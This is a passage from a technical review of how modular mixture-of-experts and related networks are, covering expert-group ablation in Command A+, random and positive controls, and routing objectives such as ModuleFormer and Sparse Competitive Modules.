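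The first step is to choose groups of experts from the routing records. Single experts make poor targets because the gate can often replace one with a near equivalent. *HDA-MoE* (2026), a study of hardware for running these models, swapped one selected expert for another that had just missed selection. When the swapped expert wasn't the gate's first choice, the layer's output kept an average cosine similarity of 0.949 to the original across four models (1 means the same direction). Masking only the first choice can miss a larger effect from the other selected experts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared replacing the first choice with replacing all the others together. The first choice mattered more in every tested layer of DeepSeek and Mixtral, but in the last layer of OLMoE, replacing the others raised the loss by 0.085 nats more than replacing the first choice.

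Salomone and colleagues passed labelled text through Command A+ and recorded how much of the gate's weight each expert received. For each function, they took the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how much more the gate uses an expert for that kind of text than for other text. They left out the shared expert.

The second step, before masking anything, is to write down which function each group should serve. Six groups and six functions make 36 combinations, and a researcher who masked first could name each group after whichever function was damaged most by masking it. Salomone and colleagues also fixed the pass mark in advance, for the same reason.

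The researchers then mask the group's experts by setting their scores to minus infinity at every layer, so the gate selects eight others and rescales their weights to add up to one. Without the rescaling, the layer's output might shrink, and later layers might fail because of its unfamiliar size rather than a missing function. A check confirmed that the masked experts went from thousands of selections to none. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses a similar mask, which lowers an expert's score to the lowest in its layer.

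After masking the group, the experimenter measures performance on every function, not just the target, because worse performance on the target shows only that the group is necessary for it.

Repeating the measurements on random groups of equal size shows how much damage comes from losing that many experts, regardless of which ones. Some damage is likely, since 16 of 128 is an eighth of the routed experts. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) shows why this control is needed, using Mamba-2, a language model that has a different kind of layer in place of attention. Removing sets of its components produced effects that seemed to differ by a factor of 4.8 to 6.4, but the ratio came from the size of the sets. The study therefore compared each set with 30 random sets of the same size.

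A random group of experts can still be too easy a comparison, because the gate may hardly use some of them for the text in question. *Knowledge Localization* adds a harder comparison by masking the experts found for one question while the model answers a different one. The same method selected these experts, so any extra damage from masking a question's own experts must come from the match between experts and question.

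Salomone and colleagues count a group as modular if it meets two conditions:

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} > \mu_{\text{rand}} + 2\sigma_{\text{rand}}, \qquad \frac{\max \Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}} \le \frac{1}{3}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the damage from masking the group, and $\mu_{\text{rand}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the damage to the same function from masking random groups. The second condition is the selectivity ratio from the first section with a threshold of one third. This threshold has no theoretical basis, so it is important to fix it beforehand.

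The lenient version of the rule uses the measured values directly. The strict version uses bootstrap confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the test items many times. It requires the upper end of the off-target interval to be below a third of the lower end of the on-target interval, which guards against a group passing because of a lucky choice of test passages.

The remaining precautions concern the measurement. A second corpus helps show whether a group of experts serves the language as a whole or only one source or style of text. A second metric can detect overlap between two functions when the first doesn't test the part they share. A positive control checks that the procedure finds modules in a model known to have them, and a negative control checks that it doesn't find them in a model that has none.

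### Six groups of experts in Command A+

The six groups covered three languages and three capabilities. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, after masking each group. The random band is the mean plus two standard deviations for random groups. The lenient rule compares the ratio with one third.

| Group | Own function (95% interval) | Random band | Largest off-target rise | Ratio | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
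|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
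| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | n/a | n/a | Fail | Fail |

Three groups pass the lenient rule, but only the Arabic group passes the strict one. The Arabic effect is large, since a rise of 1.80 nats in loss multiplies perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about six, from 8.2 to 49. The general group fails the first condition because masking it harms general reasoning no more than masking a random group might. The other five groups have a real effect on their own function, so whether they pass depends on selectivity.

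The number of modules depends heavily on the threshold. Spanish passes the lenient rule by 0.002 nats and code misses it by 0.009. A threshold of 0.25 would leave only Arabic and mathematics, and one of 0.4 would also include Spanish and code.

Groups also fail the strict rule for different reasons. For Spanish, the measured off-target effect of 0.43 is already above a third of the lower bound, which is 0.41. Mathematics has a better ratio than Arabic. Its off-target effect of 0.08 is below a third of its lower bound, 0.11, so it fails only because the uncertainty around 0.08 extends to 0.11 or beyond. The data therefore do not show that the mathematics group is entangled with general reasoning on this metric, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. The rule is also stricter than a 95 per cent test, because it combines the unfavourable ends of two intervals. A bootstrap of the ratio itself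 would measure the uncertainty more directly.

### How the verdicts change with the measurement

The Spanish group was selective on FLoRes-200, a set of passages translated into many languages, but on Wikipedia articles, masking it also raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, which put it on the threshold. The first run used weights compressed to four bits. When Salomone and colleagues repeated the test with uncompressed weights, the Spanish group went from just passing the lenient rule to missing it by 0.015 nats, while the Arabic result barely changed, at 1.81 nats.

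In their discussion, Salomone and colleagues attribute the Spanish failure to experts that the Spanish group shares with the Arabic group. The evidence for this is weak, and they are more cautious in their results section. The two groups share two experts, which is the average overlap between two random groups of 16 out of 128 (16 × 16 / 128). The damage to Arabic may also not be specific to the Spanish group. Masking random groups of 16 experts raises the loss on Arabic by up to 0.64 nats on the same two-standard-deviation measure, so an increase of 0.43 is within the range that random masking can produce.

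The rule compares the on-target effect with random groups but not the off-target effect, so a function that suffers from any damage makes every other group look less selective. Arabic seems to be such a function, since its random band is the highest of the six. Subtracting the average random effect from both numbers before taking the ratio would correct for this. The published table gives only the upper edge of each band, which is not enough to recalculate the verdicts.

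Spanish and Arabic also show a fairly clear double dissociation. Masking the Arabic group raises the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on Spanish. Masking the Spanish group raises it by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. The experts for the two languages clearly contribute different things, so whether Spanish counts as a module depends on how much effect on other languages the definition allows.

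The mathematics group looks selective when measured by the likelihood of the correct solution, but when measured by accuracy, masking it also harms general reasoning, as the first section described. Salomone and colleagues suggest that the two abilities share reasoning machinery, which matters much more when the model has to work out an answer than when it only assigns a probability to a given one. This is plausible, but the accuracy drops amount to four problems out of 25 and about nine questions out of 80, from a single run.

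Masking the code experts did not change accuracy on a programming test of 60 problems, but it raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and on the text of mathematics problems by 0.62 nats, a mathematics-to-code ratio of 0.48. On solutions, the ratio was 0.35. The experts clearly help to process code, but 60 problems are too few to tell whether the model can write code equally well without them.

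Different kinds of text can use different neurons within a shared expert. In one comparison in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, the most important neurons overlapped by 68 to 81 per cent within a domain and by 19 to 37 per cent between domains. So even if masking whole experts reliably harms two functions together, masking individual neurons might still separate them.

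### Strengths and gaps of the Command A+ study

The Arabic result is solid by the standards of this field. The effect is nearly three times the random band, holds on a corpus not used to choose the experts, and persists at full numerical precision. The wider conclusion that the other apparent modules disappear when measured carefully is less secure.

One problem is that Salomone and colleagues seem to identify an expert by its number alone and to mask the same 16 numbers in all 32 layers. They refer to the two experts that Spanish and Arabic share only as 30 and 86, without giving a layer. But the numbering is arbitrary, and nothing in training pushes expert 30 in one layer to take the same role as expert 30 in the next. Each group therefore probably includes many experts with little connection to its supposed function. Groups chosen separately in each layer might be more selective.

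The off-target column also does not fully test separation, because it compares languages only with other languages and capabilities only with other capabilities. Masking the Arabic group could harm mathematics more than it harms English without changing the ratio of 0.24.

Each random band comes from about ten draws, so its estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. This hardly matters for Arabic or code, whose effects are far above their bands, but it matters more for Chinese. The loss measurements used 80 to 150 items per function.

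The positive control tests only the routing analysis, which is less than the abstract suggests. Salomone and colleagues ran this analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where Bandarkar and colleagues had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The top experts for two languages overlapped by 0.60 and those for a language and a task by 0.19, compared with 0.49 and 0.40 in Command A+. This shows that the routing analysis can find separated groups. The paper reports no ablation of Qwen3, so the control does not test the one-third rule. The Arabic result shows that a group can pass the rule, but it does not measure how often the rule misses a real module.

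The researchers acknowledge that they ran no negative control. One could shuffle the labels on the text, choose groups from the shuffled records and put them through the whole procedure. If some of those groups passed, the rule would be too loose. A better positive control would mask experts in a model whose trainers had assigned each expert a role.

Salomone and colleagues also propose that languages separate more cleanly than capabilities because the gate can easily pick out a distinct script and vocabulary. But Chinese has both and has the worst ratio in the table. With only one surviving group in one model, we cannot tell what makes Arabic different. Salomone and colleagues do not claim that the one-in-six count applies to other models.

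The study suggests that routing statistics are an unreliable guide to the effects of masking experts. Masking up to 32 of the experts that the model uses most widely across functions cut accuracy on the general test by only about 0.11, with no sudden collapse. Masking a group of experts with high lift tended to have a large effect on the group's own function, but high lift did not predict whether other functions would be spared.

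### Does it matter which expert the gate picks?

Group ablation assumes that the gate's choices matter. A simpler test overrides the gate and sends each input to a random expert. Ly, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors*, did this with a simulated humanoid robot. Five expert networks control its movements, and a gate weights them using a map of the ground around the robot's feet. In the main version, the researchers assigned each expert to one kind of terrain, such as stairs or hurdles, and trained the gate on terrain labels. In another version, the gate learned from the reward and a load-balancing term, without terrain labels.

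They ran the finished controllers under several forced routing rules. The table gives the percentage change in average reward compared with normal operation. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the average reward became negative.

| Routing rule | Gate trained on labels | Label-free gate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gate's top choice | +1.8 | −101 |
| One random expert at each step | −61.1 | −121 |
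| All experts weighted equally | −34.0 | −5 |

With labels, using only the gate's top choice does not reduce performance, but using a random expert greatly reduces it, so the gate selects experts that suit the situation. The label-free gate fails this test because its top choice performs almost as badly as a random expert. Ignoring the gate and averaging all five experts changes performance little.

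Ly and colleagues call this second pattern an ensemble, but the experts cannot be copies of one another, or any one of them could have controlled the robot alone. More likely, the experts learned to work as a blend, compensating for one another's errors as they do under the blended loss of Jacobs and colleagues. The gate's average entropy was 1.58 nats, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five equal weights, so no expert had to act alone during training.

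Three other label-free designs did no better. Removing the balancing term made the gate's weights somewhat less even, but using only its top-weighted expert still cut the reward by 108 per cent, compared with 123 per cent for a random expert. Another gate received a learned summary of the robot's camera images. A simple classifier could identify the terrain from this summary 60 per cent of the time (chance was 20 per cent), but the gate used almost none of that information. The last design, a clustering method from an earlier robotics paper, also gave the experts nearly equal weights.

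These failures do not show that label-free gates can't divide such a task. Each training episode took place on a single terrain, and a controller with one expert did as well there as controllers with five, so training put little pressure on the experts to specialise. The random test is also harsher than necessary. It draws a new expert at each of 50 steps per second, which changes the expert about 40 times a second, and some of the 61 per cent loss must come from this switching. Ly and colleagues did not try keeping one random expert for a whole episode, which would avoid the problem. Even the labelled result doesn't establish that each expert serves only its own terrain, because the reported rewards are averages over all terrains. Forcing each expert onto each terrain in turn would establish whether it does.

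*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) applies a related test to four language models. For each token, it compares the experts the gate selected with random selections of the same number, scoring each selection by the probability it gives to the next token in a correct piece of reasoning. The gate selects well when the model is confident. On the uncertain tokens that decide hard problems, better selections exist, but the gate's preferences barely predict which they are. Finding better selections is only weak evidence of a fault in the gate, since the best of many random draws will often beat any fixed choice. However, retraining only the last layer's gate changed how often two of the models solved competition mathematics problems, so at least part of the problem is in the gate. An ablation that relies on the gate to identify the important experts may therefore work worst on difficult text.

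### Different parts that do the same work

Two groups of experts can be separate and still perform the same computation, like the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found in one network. Ablation cannot reveal this, but substituting one group for the other can. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) developed such a test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal connections that are enough to perform a task. They used five language models from the Pythia family, which have no experts.

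The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. For example, given A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, a model should produce D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model. The circuits looked specialised because those from different bands overlapped slightly less than repeated extractions from the same band, a difference that was statistically reliable in every model.

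To see whether the differences mattered, they started from a core of connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition where the connections were found}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the added connections help everywhere, and a ratio near 0 means that they help only in their own condition. In the model with 410 million parameters, the gains were 0.434 and 0.450, which gives a ratio of 0.96. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the gains depend on which connections are added. These connections help almost equally whatever the frequency of the tokens, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call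 phantom specialisation.

They also ran a positive control, which the Command A+ study lacks. They trained ten small Transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or look up an answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six of them, ablation confirmed a double dissociation, in which copying depended on attention in the later layers and lookup depended on the feed-forward networks there. Connections found for one task did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.056). The same procedure can therefore detect real functional differences, at least in small networks built to contain them.

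An equivalent test for a mixture of experts would keep the experts that chemistry and law have in common, add those used only for chemistry, and measure performance on law. Ai2 keeps an eighth of the experts in its EMO model for a given subject, which tests whether they are sufficient for that subject. The transfer test would also run them on a subject they weren't chosen for. This is easy in an MoE because all the experts in a layer accept the same hidden states.

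The result can depend on how finely the experimenter selects which parts of the network to keep. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, rather than only the selected ones, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. Keeping a whole expert is similarly coarse, so a group of experts may perform well on a second subject because it contains separate machinery for each subject.

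### Changing the output through single experts

The clearest positive results for single experts come from much smaller models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back. The gate places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts most closely aligned with each token.

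Each expert writes only one direction, so it can be labelled by the words whose scores it raises most. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. About 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts had their top ten words in a single clear category. Most of the rest were moderately mixed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such experts have one meaning by construction.

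Blocking one expert labelled as temporal cut the probability of time words by 33.7 per cent on relevant prompts. Blocking a geographic expert cut the probability of place words by 23.2 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the gate rarely selected them on the test prompts. In each case, blocking one random expert changed nothing.

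That random comparison is weak, even though the two groups are the same size. The model selects 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert is active for only about 1 per cent of tokens, and blocking an idle expert cannot change the output. A fair comparison would block a different expert that the gate had selected.

In a separate experiment, they did remove active experts. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", disabling one expert in the seventh layer lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. The expert therefore contributed to that prediction, but other medical words may have become more likely without it.

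Ternovtsii and Bilak could also push the output towards a category by moving the token's position closer to an expert's. Across 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for", this raised the probability of time words by a median of 321 per cent. But moving the token changes its similarity to every expert in the layer, so the effect does not come from one expert alone. When they steered towards both a temporal and a geographic expert in the same layer, the increase in time words shrank from 567 to 41 per cent. Steering in two different layers preserved most of both effects.

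Ternovtsii and Bilak measured off-target effects only in part. Steering one category changed the others by less than 10 per cent. Rewriting the geographic expert's output direction cut the probability of place words by 45.8 per cent and left a set of control prompts unchanged, which is the best evidence of selectivity in the study. For the blocking experiments, they report the change in the target category and in the output as a whole, but not in each of the other categories. Their results therefore show that individual experts can have predictable effects on the output, but do not include the selectivity ratio used to test the Command A+ groups. Calculating it would require blocking the temporal expert and measuring place words, numbers and the other categories on prompts where the model would normally produce them.

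## Training objectives that make modules compete for inputs

The load-balancing loss rewards only an even spread of inputs over the experts. Several research groups have used an objective that also rewards the gate for making a definite choice on each input. This objective needs no role labels and amounts to maximising the mutual information between the input and the selected module.

### Confident choices and varied use

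Suppose the gate gives module $m$ a probability $q(m\mid x)$ for input $x$, and let $\bar q(m)$ be the average of these probabilities over a batch of $B$ inputs. The entropy $H$ of a set of probabilities is 0 if one of them is 1, and reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ if all $K$ are equal. The routing loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_x H\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\big) - H(\bar q)$$

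The first term falls as the gate concentrates its weight on fewer modules for each input, and the second falls as the modules' average use becomes more even. Both are needed because the gate could minimise the first alone by sending every input to one module, and the second alone by weighting all modules equally on every input.

The link to mutual information takes two lines. If every input in the batch has probability $1/B$, then

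$$I(X;M) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_x\sum_m q(m\mid x)\,\ln\frac{q(m\mid x)}{\bar q(m)} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_x H\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\big) + H(\bar q) = -L_{\text{route}}$$

The second step splits the logarithm and uses the fact that $q(m\mid x)$ averages to $\bar q(m)$. The table gives the values for four modules, in nats.

| Behaviour of the gate | Average entropy per input | Entropy of average use | Mutual information |
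|---|---|---|---|
| The same module every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights on every input | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7 on one module and 0.1 on each of the others, with each module favoured equally often | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0.45 |
| Full weight on one module, with each module chosen equally often | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The last row is the maximum, and a gate can reach it without learning anything about the kinds of input. For example, a gate can divide eight photographs, two each of dogs, cats, lorries and boats, equally among four modules in 2,520 ways. Only 24 of these put both photographs of each kind in the same module, but all 2,520 score 1.39. If training finds one of the 24, something other than the routing loss must have led it there. The task loss can favour these groupings because a module improves faster on inputs that need similar processing. The network's architecture also helps, since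 similar inputs tend to produce similar activations and therefore similar routing.

Task labels would help rule out many arbitrary ways of dividing inputs among experts. *Mod-Squad* (2022) trains networks on several labelled tasks at once and uses the mutual information between experts and tasks, instead of between experts and inputs. Assigning each task's inputs to experts at random therefore scores zero. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) is closer to the label-free version. Its two entropy losses add up to the negative mutual information between experts and tokens, calculated separately for images and text.

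In *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026) started four networks from the same pretrained weights and trained them on six sets of images: aerial photographs, driving scenes, faces, flowers and two collections of robot manipulation. Each network saw 30 per cent of an image and had to predict the features that a frozen vision model computes for the rest. As a control, they split the training images into four random subsets and trained one network on each. This split is meaningless, but it has the maximum mutual information with the training inputs because it assigns each image to exactly one network and gives every network an equal load.

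The specialisation and utilisation scores are both based on which network has the lowest error on each test image when working alone, so neither depends on where a router sends the image. Specialisation is the mutual information between the identity of that best network and the image's domain, divided by the smaller of their two entropies. Utilisation is the entropy of the best network's identity, divided by $\ln K$. With the random split, utilisation was 0.999 and specialisation 0.011. Performance was measured by how often the true position of a feature was among its five closest matches. It was 0.650 for the random split even when the best network handled each image, compared with 0.653 for a single network trained on all the images. When a router learned from the networks' errors, specialisation rose to 0.788 and the best-network performance to 0.678.

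The balancing term was still necessary. In a version where every network had its own router, removing it made the routers collapse within four passes through the data, and one network became the best on 90 per cent of images.

### Mutual information between tokens and experts

*ModuleFormer* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the mutual-information objective in language models, in place of the usual load-balancing loss. Its models have 32 feed-forward experts in each layer and also divide attention into modules that a gate selects. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, perplexity was 17.47 with the mutual-information loss, 18.20 with a common balancing loss and 19.36 with neither. On five tests of question answering and common sense, the mutual-information loss did better than the balancing loss on two and worse on three.

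The gate's use of experts differed more between domains under the mutual-information loss. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of greater modularity, but it measures only how the gate routes inputs.

Their pruning test comes closer to showing that pretraining had already separated code from everything else. They fine-tuned a model on Python code while minimising the entropy of average expert use, which reverses the second term of the objective and concentrates computation in fewer experts. They could then remove the least-used modules, amounting to 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters, without lowering the score on a programming test. However, the fine-tuning may have moved the necessary computation into the remaining experts, so the result shows only that the model can be made compact for one purpose.

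Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found no advantage over a standard MoE. Performance fell sharply when they kept fewer than 40 per cent of the experts. They also criticise the original study for comparing ModuleFormer only with dense models. Their criticism overlooks the study's comparison of balancing losses, but it is fair for the pruning test, where the alternatives were versions of the same model with whole layers removed.

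A likely explanation is that the objective, which uses the mutual information between single tokens and experts, does not favour a division by subject over a division by type of word. A gate that sends prepositions to one expert, names to another and punctuation to a third can choose experts confidently and use them evenly, and this division may well help to predict the next word. But a medical article contains all three types of token, so it needs all three experts.

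### Sparse Competitive Modules

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, apply the objective to an ordinary image classifier without adding a gate. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM), divides the neurons of a layer into $K$ groups and uses the strength of each group's response to choose between them. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, the energy of module $k$ and its routing probability are

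$$E_k(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in k} h_i(x)^2}, \qquad q_k(x) = \frac{e^{E_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{E_j(x)/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the strongest module. The network keeps the output of the module with the most energy and sets the others to zero, in training and afterwards. The classification loss therefore trains only the selected module in that layer. The routing loss, which has a weight of 0.1, uses the probabilities from before this hard choice, so it can adjust the energies of all the modules.

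With energies of 6, 4, 3 and 3 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Doubling all four energies raises the first probability to 0.98 but leaves the choice of module unchanged. The network can therefore reduce part of the routing loss by making its activations larger, without changing the division of labour. Choosing by energy also saves no computation within the layer, because every module has to compute its output before the network can compare them.

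At first, the modules were blocks of equal size, but most experiments use a version in which their widths are learned. The neurons lie on a circle, with the centres of the modules evenly spaced around it. The researchers use a circle because a line would leave the two end modules with only one neighbour each. A neuron's membership in each module falls off with distance from that module's centre, following a Gaussian curve. The widths of the curves have a fixed total, so one module can grow only if others shrink. The boundaries are soft, and a neuron midway between two modules of equal width belongs equally to both.

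The main tests used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The classifier has three convolutional layers, then three fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons each (fc1, fc2 and fc3). The table shows the results with four modules in fc2. One baseline penalises connections between predefined groups of neurons.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Mutual information between class and module (nats) |
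|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77 | 0.036 |
| Penalty on connections between groups | 57.67 | 0.049 |
| SCM | 57.84 | 0.649 |

In the two baselines, all the groups stay active, and the one with the most energy counts as the module. SCM makes the choice of module 18 times as informative about the class, while accuracy falls by just under one point. The routing loss never uses the class labels and could also be satisfied by meaningless partitions, so this is a real improvement over those. The choice still carries less than half of the possible 1.39 nats of information about the class. Once the class is known, the remaining uncertainty about the module is about the same as in an even choice between two modules.

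The division of classes among modules partly follows broader categories. Classes from the same group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Networks with more modules also tended to subdivide the groups formed by networks with fewer, but only loosely. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a four-module network, 28 per cent still shared one in a separately trained eight-module network, compared with 14 per cent for random assignments. The figure would be 48 per cent if each of four equal modules had split exactly in two.

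Rossigneux and Haroun also replaced the energy rule with a learned linear gate.

| Modules | SCM accuracy (%) | Learned gate accuracy (%) | SCM mutual information | Learned gate mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.92 | 57.60 | 0.638 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 57.79 | 55.50 | 0.891 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 56.81 | 51.00 | 1.297 | 0.90 |

With four modules, the difference in accuracy is within the variation between runs. With 16, the learned gate is almost six points less accurate and also less specialised. However, the learned gate was also trained with standard load-balancing losses instead of the entropy terms, so the energy rule may not explain the gap. Training a learned gate with the same entropy terms would test this. Learning the module widths also helps, since SCM's mutual information was only 0.409 with four modules of fixed, equal width.

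SCM also worked in two stronger image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a small vision Transformer. Mutual information with four modules was between 1.07 and 1.13 nats, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary networks.

### What the ablations of these modules show

Rossigneux and Haroun tested for causal separation by removing the modules one at a time. They assigned each class to the module the network selects most often for it, then compared the drop in accuracy on a module's own classes with the drop on all other classes. The tested network had four modules in fc2 and four in fc3. The drops and the gap between them are in percentage points, and the ratio is the drop on other classes divided by the drop on a module's own classes.

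| Training | Layer | Own classes | Other classes | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | fc2 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary | fc2 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 0.67 |
| Connection penalty | fc2 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 0.41 |
| SCM | fc3 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | fc3 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 0.66 |
| Connection penalty | fc3 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 0.43 |

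In fc2, SCM raises the gap by only 0.41 points, from 10.58 in an ordinary network cut into four arbitrary blocks. The gaps for SCM's individual fc2 modules range from 5.61 to 15.40, so a difference this small in a single training run means little. The ordinary network's gap is probably large because the test assigns each class to the block that responds to it most strongly. Deleting the largest part of a layer's response is likely to do the most damage, whether or not training has organised that layer.

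The ratio of off-target to on-target damage is more favourable to SCM, falling from 0.67 to 0.51. Removing an SCM module does less damage overall, and the damage to other classes shrinks proportionally more than the damage to the module's own classes. But classes supposedly handled by other modules still suffer about half as much damage as the module's own.

The fc3 result is much better, with a gap of 18.15 points instead of 6.77. Every SCM module has a larger gap than any block of the ordinary network. For the best module, accuracy falls by 34.21 points on its own classes and 5.53 on the others, a ratio of 0.16.

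The mutual information between module choice and class was 0.615 nats in fc2 and 0.307 in fc3 of this network, even though fc3 has the more selective modules. Similarly, the connection penalty produced a lower ratio than SCM in fc2, although its choice of module carried almost no information about the class. However, it divided the classes very unevenly, with one module having 69 of the 100 classes in fc2 and one having 86 in fc3. SCM's modules each have between 23 and 28.

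SCM is also hard to compare with the ordinary network, where every image uses all four blocks and removing one can affect any image. If the SCM ablations used the normal rule of one active module per layer, an image sent to another module could suffer only through neurons that the two modules share. Much of the damage to "other classes" would then come from images of those classes that the network had sent to the missing module. This damage would show that classes don't map cleanly to modules, not that the modules depend on one another. Measuring the damage separately for images that do and do not use the missing module would distinguish these two explanations.

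The SCM ratios of 0.51 and 0.34 look similar to those for Command A+, where Salomone and colleagues set a limit of one third, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. Salomone and colleagues used the largest off-target effect, while the SCM ratios average over all the other classes, which can hide severe damage to a few of them. The Command A+ ratios in the main test also come from changes in likelihood rather than accuracy. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy doesn't change but the loss rises by 0.41 nats. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss rises by 4.6 nats, even though the answer was probably wrong already. The same ablation could therefore give a higher or lower ratio on the other scale. Rossigneux and Haroun also didn't ablate random groups of neurons of the same size as a control.

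### Modules that work alone and modules that work together

SCM's hard choice matters as much as its routing loss. As a control, Rossigneux and Haroun trained with the same loss but kept all the modules active. The energies still came to carry information about the class, but accuracy was poor when the researchers kept only the strongest module at test time, because that module had never been trained to produce an answer without the others.

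The reverse change also lowers accuracy. A network trained with one active module in each of fc2 and fc3 reached 59.42 per cent, but only 36.24 per cent with all its modules switched on, because they had not learned to combine their outputs. With routing in fc2 alone, accuracy fell less, from 58.06 to 53.54 per cent. Combining independent modules therefore does not automatically improve performance, and a designer has to decide during training how the modules will run later.

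Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, measured both sides of this trade in a language model. They divide the training data by a competition that ignores the experts' errors. Every prompt is a point $b$ in a space of traits, and expert $i$ has a position $x_i$ in the same space. The expert's share of the prompt is

$$G_i(b) = \frac{f(x_i, b)}{\sum_j f(x_j, b)}$$

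where, in the simplest case, $f$ falls with distance. An algorithm moves each expert in the direction that increases its average share. The shares add up to one for every prompt, so an expert can gain only at the expense of others. They determine how much each expert trains on each prompt, and later which experts answer it.

Whether the experts spread out depends on how far their influence reaches. If $f$ is a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, and the prompts have variance $v$ along the direction in which they vary most, the general stability condition in the paper reduces to a simple rule. A cluster of $N$ experts in one place breaks up when

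$$\sigma^2 < \frac{N-2}{N-1}\,v$$

For seven experts, this means a width below about 0.91 standard deviations. For two experts, the right-hand side is zero, so they stay together at any width.

The main experiment added seven adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 28,355 records came from seven benchmarks on subjects such as privacy, hallucination and attempts to bypass safety training. The benchmarks' labels helped to define the space of traits, but nobody assigned experts to regions of it. When Lovett and colleagues built the space by clustering the prompts instead, the method kept about 83 per cent of its advantage over a single shared adapter.

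The expert with the largest share also had the lowest loss on about 90 per cent of test prompts, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares between prompts. The table compares three ways to train the experts. The middle column shows the advantage, in nats, over one shared adapter when the best single expert is chosen for each prompt in hindsight.

| Training | Advantage of the best single expert | Loss with all experts blended |
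|---|---|---|
| Experts and a learned gate together | 0.05 to 0.09 | 1.886 (dense softmax gate) |
| Experts together, with the game's shares as a fixed gate | 0.125 | 1.911 |
| Experts separately, with the game's shares | 0.143 | 1.890 |

The dense gate has the lowest blended loss, but its lead of 0.0035 nats over the separately trained experts is within the variation between runs, and each value comes from a single run. Its individual experts are much weaker. Lovett and colleagues describe such experts as working only when blended, which is a little too strong, since the best of them still beats the shared adapter when chosen in hindsight. The first two rows give the most direct comparison because their models took the same amount of computation to train. Fixing the gate makes the experts better alone but the blend worse. Training the experts separately largely avoids making the blend worse,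 but it takes seven times the computation.

Competition may not be essential, because positions from soft k-means, a standard clustering method, worked as well as those from the game. Both methods assign data to experts without using the experts' performance, which makes the experts less likely to specialise in correcting one another's errors.

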